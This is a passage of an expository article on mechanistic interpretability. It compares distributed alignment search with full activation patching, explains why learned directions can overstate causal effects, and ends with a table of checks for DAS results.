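Makelov and colleagues also measured overfitting on the IOI task. They trained DAS in every layer on sentences that used one template and two names, then tested the directions on the full range of names and templates. The FLDD was much higher on the training sentences than on the test sentences, so overfitting was a problem. The FLDD was highest in layer 8 and its neighbours, where the position signal passes through the model, and stayed low elsewhere. They had expected DAS to find a working direction in any layer with so small a dataset.

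## What follows for DAS and other learned interventions

The two sides gave different advice to researchers who use DAS. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where earlier components cannot send information around the patch. They also recommend checking more than a direction's effect on the output, as they did when they compared their residual direction with what the Name Movers read. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples, testing on separate ones and scoring the result by IIA. They argue that the higher the IIA, the more confidently a researcher can treat the high-level causal model as a stand-in for the network.

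A researcher could follow all of this advice at once. Most of the evidence behind it came from two tasks in two sizes of GPT-2, but later experiments have tested DAS much more widely.

### Why part of an activation can have a larger effect than all of it

In November 2026, Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz published *Whose Effect Is It?*, a broad comparison of DAS with full patching. The paper starts from published results in which patching a learned direction often changes the output more than full patching does, even though full patching includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz call the difference the excess, and ask whether it comes from the network or from the way DAS is trained.

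They measure the output by the log-odds of the source input's answer over the base input's answer. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations at the patched place, and let w be the gradient of the log-odds there. To first order, meaning that we treat the rest of the network as linear between the two activations, full patching changes the log-odds by w·Δ. Patching along a direction d of length one moves the activation by (d·Δ)d, so it changes the log-odds by

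(w·d)(d·Δ)

Summing this product over a complete set of perpendicular directions gives w·Δ, the effect of full patching. Patching one direction therefore has a larger effect than full patching exactly when the remaining directions together push the output back. A larger effect does not necessarily mean that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

For one pair of inputs, the product is largest when d lies halfway between w and Δ, where it equals

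½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

This is larger than w·Δ unless w and Δ point the same way. For example, if w = (0, 1) and Δ = (1, 0), the inputs differ only along the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second, so full patching has no effect. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of ½, and patching along the perpendicular (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −½. Makelov and colleagues described this case, in which the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

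If w is (1, 1) instead, full patching has an effect of 1 and the best direction has an effect of about 1.21. The extra effect still comes from moving the activation along the second coordinate, where the inputs do not differ. But the patched location now does affect the output, and the learned direction only overstates the size of that effect. The illusory direction is the extreme case of this much more common overstatement.

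The formula also applies to the toy network from the original dispute, where w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (x′ − x)(1, 0, 1). The largest possible effect is ½(1 + √10), or about 2.08, times that of full patching. This is exact because the network is linear. The direction that achieves it, roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), mixes all three hidden units. When x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching along it raises the output to about 9.3, while patching the third unit or the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives 5. A search that rewarded only a larger output would therefore choose neither of the two directions in dispute.

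### The training objective produces most of the excess

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding higher log-odds until the target answer is almost certain. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with a squared-error loss whose target is the total effect, the change in log-odds when the source input replaces the base input. The squared error penalises a patch if its effect is larger or smaller than the total effect.

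They used 90 tasks, covering grammar, sentiment, facts and IOI, and fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They first trained single directions just before the output, in the last layer's residual stream at the last token. Everything that affects the answer passes through this activation, so patching all of it produces exactly the total effect. Some direction could exceed the total effect in 1,124 of the 1,168 task-model combinations they analysed. Cross-entropy DAS exceeded it in 1,096 of those, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When they trained from the same starting directions with squared error instead, the resulting effects differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%.

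Since only the objective changed, it must account for most of the excess. The network still limits how large the effect can be. In tasks with two possible answers, the average change in the activation and the direction that the output depends on were typically about 80 degrees apart. At that angle, the formula allows an effect up to about 3.3 times that of full patching. In all three model families that Tanyel and Ayvaz compared by size, the excess was larger in the largest model than in the smallest.

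This affects how to read some published rankings. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, ranks methods by the size of their effects, and DAS typically scores two to three times as high as full patching. The other methods rarely exceed full patching. CausalGym also reports a score that subtracts each method's result on a control task with arbitrary labels. On that score, DAS does no better than full patching on the median task in seven of the nine model sizes.

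Bao and colleagues argue that maximising the probability of an answer makes interventions prone to overfitting. Their variant of DAS, CDAS, instead trains the patched model to match the source run's whole next-token distribution. When Tanyel and Ayvaz tried this objective just before the output, the median effect was between 0.91 and 1.06 times the total effect, depending on the model.

### The residual stream is not always a bottleneck

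Tanyel and Ayvaz then searched inside six small models, at every second layer and at the last token of each segment of the sentence. Cross-entropy DAS significantly exceeded full patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the difference between the inputs could reach.

In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review containing either "cherished" or "hated". Full patching at this verb in layer 10 produced 0.09 of the total effect, while DAS produced 0.86. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights at their unpatched values, the DAS effect fell to 0.09. The learned direction worked mainly by increasing the last token's attention to the verb.

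At 4,300 places, DAS moved the output towards the source's answer although full patching showed no significant positive effect. This remained true when each place was patched together with one other segment in the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 of the total effect, and nine in ten were below 0.43. Holding the attention weights fixed removed three quarters of the sum of these effects.

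All these places are in the residual stream, so searching there does not by itself rule out the problem that Makelov and colleagues found in MLP layers. Their argument was about bottlenecks, and a single token position is only a partial bottleneck because later layers also read other positions. The same was true of their residual direction, since the Name Movers still read the names from earlier tokens. At a complete bottleneck, full patching always produces the total effect, so DAS cannot make an unused place look active. It can still exaggerate the effect, as it did just before the output.

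Changing the objective does not solve this problem inside the network unless the target also changes. When DAS was trained with a squared error to match the total effect, it still moved the output at 4,354 places where full patching showed no significant positive effect. With the CDAS objective, it did so at 3,720. Both objectives train an intervention at one place to reproduce the effect of the entire input, even if that place normally contributes nothing. When the squared error instead used the effect of full patching at the same place as its target, the intervention's effect ended up close to that target.

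Tanyel and Ayvaz do not say whether the effects at these places are illusions or evidence of latent causal structure. The comparison with full patching measures how much of an effect the network normally produces at a place, and both sides could accept that measurement.

### What separate test examples and IIA can detect

Testing on separate examples removes the part of an effect that depends on particular training examples, but DAS can also exceed the total effect through a change that works on every example of the task. On IOI templates absent from training, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 13 models tested with two names. On new prompts about facts, it exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could.

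More demanding tests reduced the excess. The median effect of DAS fell to 0.45 of the total effect when the test sentences used different grammatical constructions, and to 0.83 when a direction trained on movie reviews was tested on other sentiment templates. This supports Wu and colleagues' emphasis on generalisation, but it also means new names or prompts are a weaker test than new kinds of sentence.

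IIA also detects only some of the excess. Just before the output, DAS had a significantly higher IIA than full patching in 555 of the 1,103 cases where its effect was larger. In 317 cases both had an IIA of 100%, so IIA could not show a difference. IIA would miss most of the small effects at the 4,300 places, because reversing a typical answer takes about half the total effect and few of those effects are that large.

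A high IIA is also uninformative if the search is too flexible. DAS rotates the activation, which is a linear operation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then perform the algorithm's computation itself.

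They confirmed this by reaching 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect object identification task in language models with random weights. Such models cannot do the task, so the score is not evidence of how a model would solve it. Restricting the search to linear maps avoids this result, but the score can still be too high, since a single direction is enough to inflate it.

### Activations that the network does not normally produce

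Another approach is to check whether a patch creates unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that this happens easily. For example, if a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. Their experiments with three common methods, including Boundless DAS, also produced patched activations that departed from the natural distribution.

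A departure from natural activations can be harmless, for example when it lies entirely in the nullspace of the next weight matrix. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in ways the experiment does not test. Whether it does harm depends on the claim, because a change that leaves a layer's output intact can still mislead someone studying individual weights within the layer. Grant and colleagues added a training loss that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones, and in a 7-billion-parameter model this reduced the departures without lowering accuracy.

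Distance from natural activations is a poor warning sign on its own, however. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added artificial pathways to four language models. These pathways were inactive on every normal prompt in the experiment, so any patch that needed them was using the wrong mechanism. On a task about pronouns, the distance from a patched activation to the nearest natural one identified such patches worse than chance in every model, because patches that used an artificial pathway tended to stay closer to natural activations.

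Liu and Chen had more success looking at later layers. They limited the activation of each MLP neuron in those layers to its range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. This worked well when the artificial pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, but much less reliably when only the combination of values was unusual.

DAS readily used the added pathways. In the pronoun task, when these pathways visibly affected individual neurons, they supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. But in the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the main known signal, it did produce candidates in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of its successes on a grammar task relied on such neurons.

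The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia do not contradict Tanyel and Ayvaz's results. Liu and Chen's test limits MLP neurons at the last token, but much of the effect that Tanyel and Ayvaz found depends on changes in attention. A patch can redirect attention without pushing any later neuron outside its usual range.

### How far full patching can serve as a reference

Full patching involves no training, so it cannot overfit or be optimized for a larger effect. But *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect it measures for a component includes that component's interactions with others. These interactions can grow as the clean and patched activations move further apart, and they are negligible when the network is nearly linear between them. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, they made some components look unimportant and exaggerated the importance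 of others.

A zero effect from full patching therefore does not prove that the network never uses a place. Tanyel and Ayvaz partly address this by also patching each place together with one other segment. DAS still significantly exceeded this stronger reference at 15,998 places. Their method could miss effects that require three or more segments, or several layers at once.

The two inputs also need to differ in little besides the concept, because full patching copies every other difference too. In some CausalGym agreement tasks, the inputs differ in both the subject noun and its number. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations of task and model, so the change of noun did not explain the excess in those cases.

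### Checks for a DAS result

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should match each claim to its evidence, and that a successful intervention supports only claims about the conditions tested.

For DAS, full patching at the same location is the additional evidence that takes the least compute to obtain. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the learned intervention divided by the effect of full patching, with a confidence interval. If the ratio is above one, the excess is not additional evidence about the location. If full patching has no positive effect, the effect of the learned intervention is not evidence that the network uses the location. Their full check, including a run with attention held fixed, takes at most five patched runs per test pair.

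By this standard, the MLP direction in the IOI experiment fails, while the residual direction has a real effect that DAS overstates by about 14%. The ratio does not show whether a direction represents the intended concept, so the other checks still matter:

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full patching at the same place, alone and with other places | How much of the effect the network normally produces there | Signals that cancel, or effects that need many places |
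| Training again with the effect of full patching as the target | Whether the excess comes from the objective | Whether the new direction represents the concept |
| Holding attention weights fixed | Whether the patch works by changing attention | Unused pathways that do not depend on attention |
| Removing the nullspace part of an MLP direction | Whether the effect needs variation that W_out normally discards | Similar combinations outside the nullspace |
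| Testing on new examples and new kinds of sentence | Whether the direction generalises | An unused pathway that works on all of them |
| Repeating the search with random weights | What DAS can find without learned structure | Whether the trained layer also contributes |
| Limiting later neurons to their normal ranges | Whether the patch relies on unusual neuron values | Unusual combinations of normal values |
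| Comparing the direction with what earlier components write and later ones read | Whether the network itself uses the direction | Components that the researcher has not identified |
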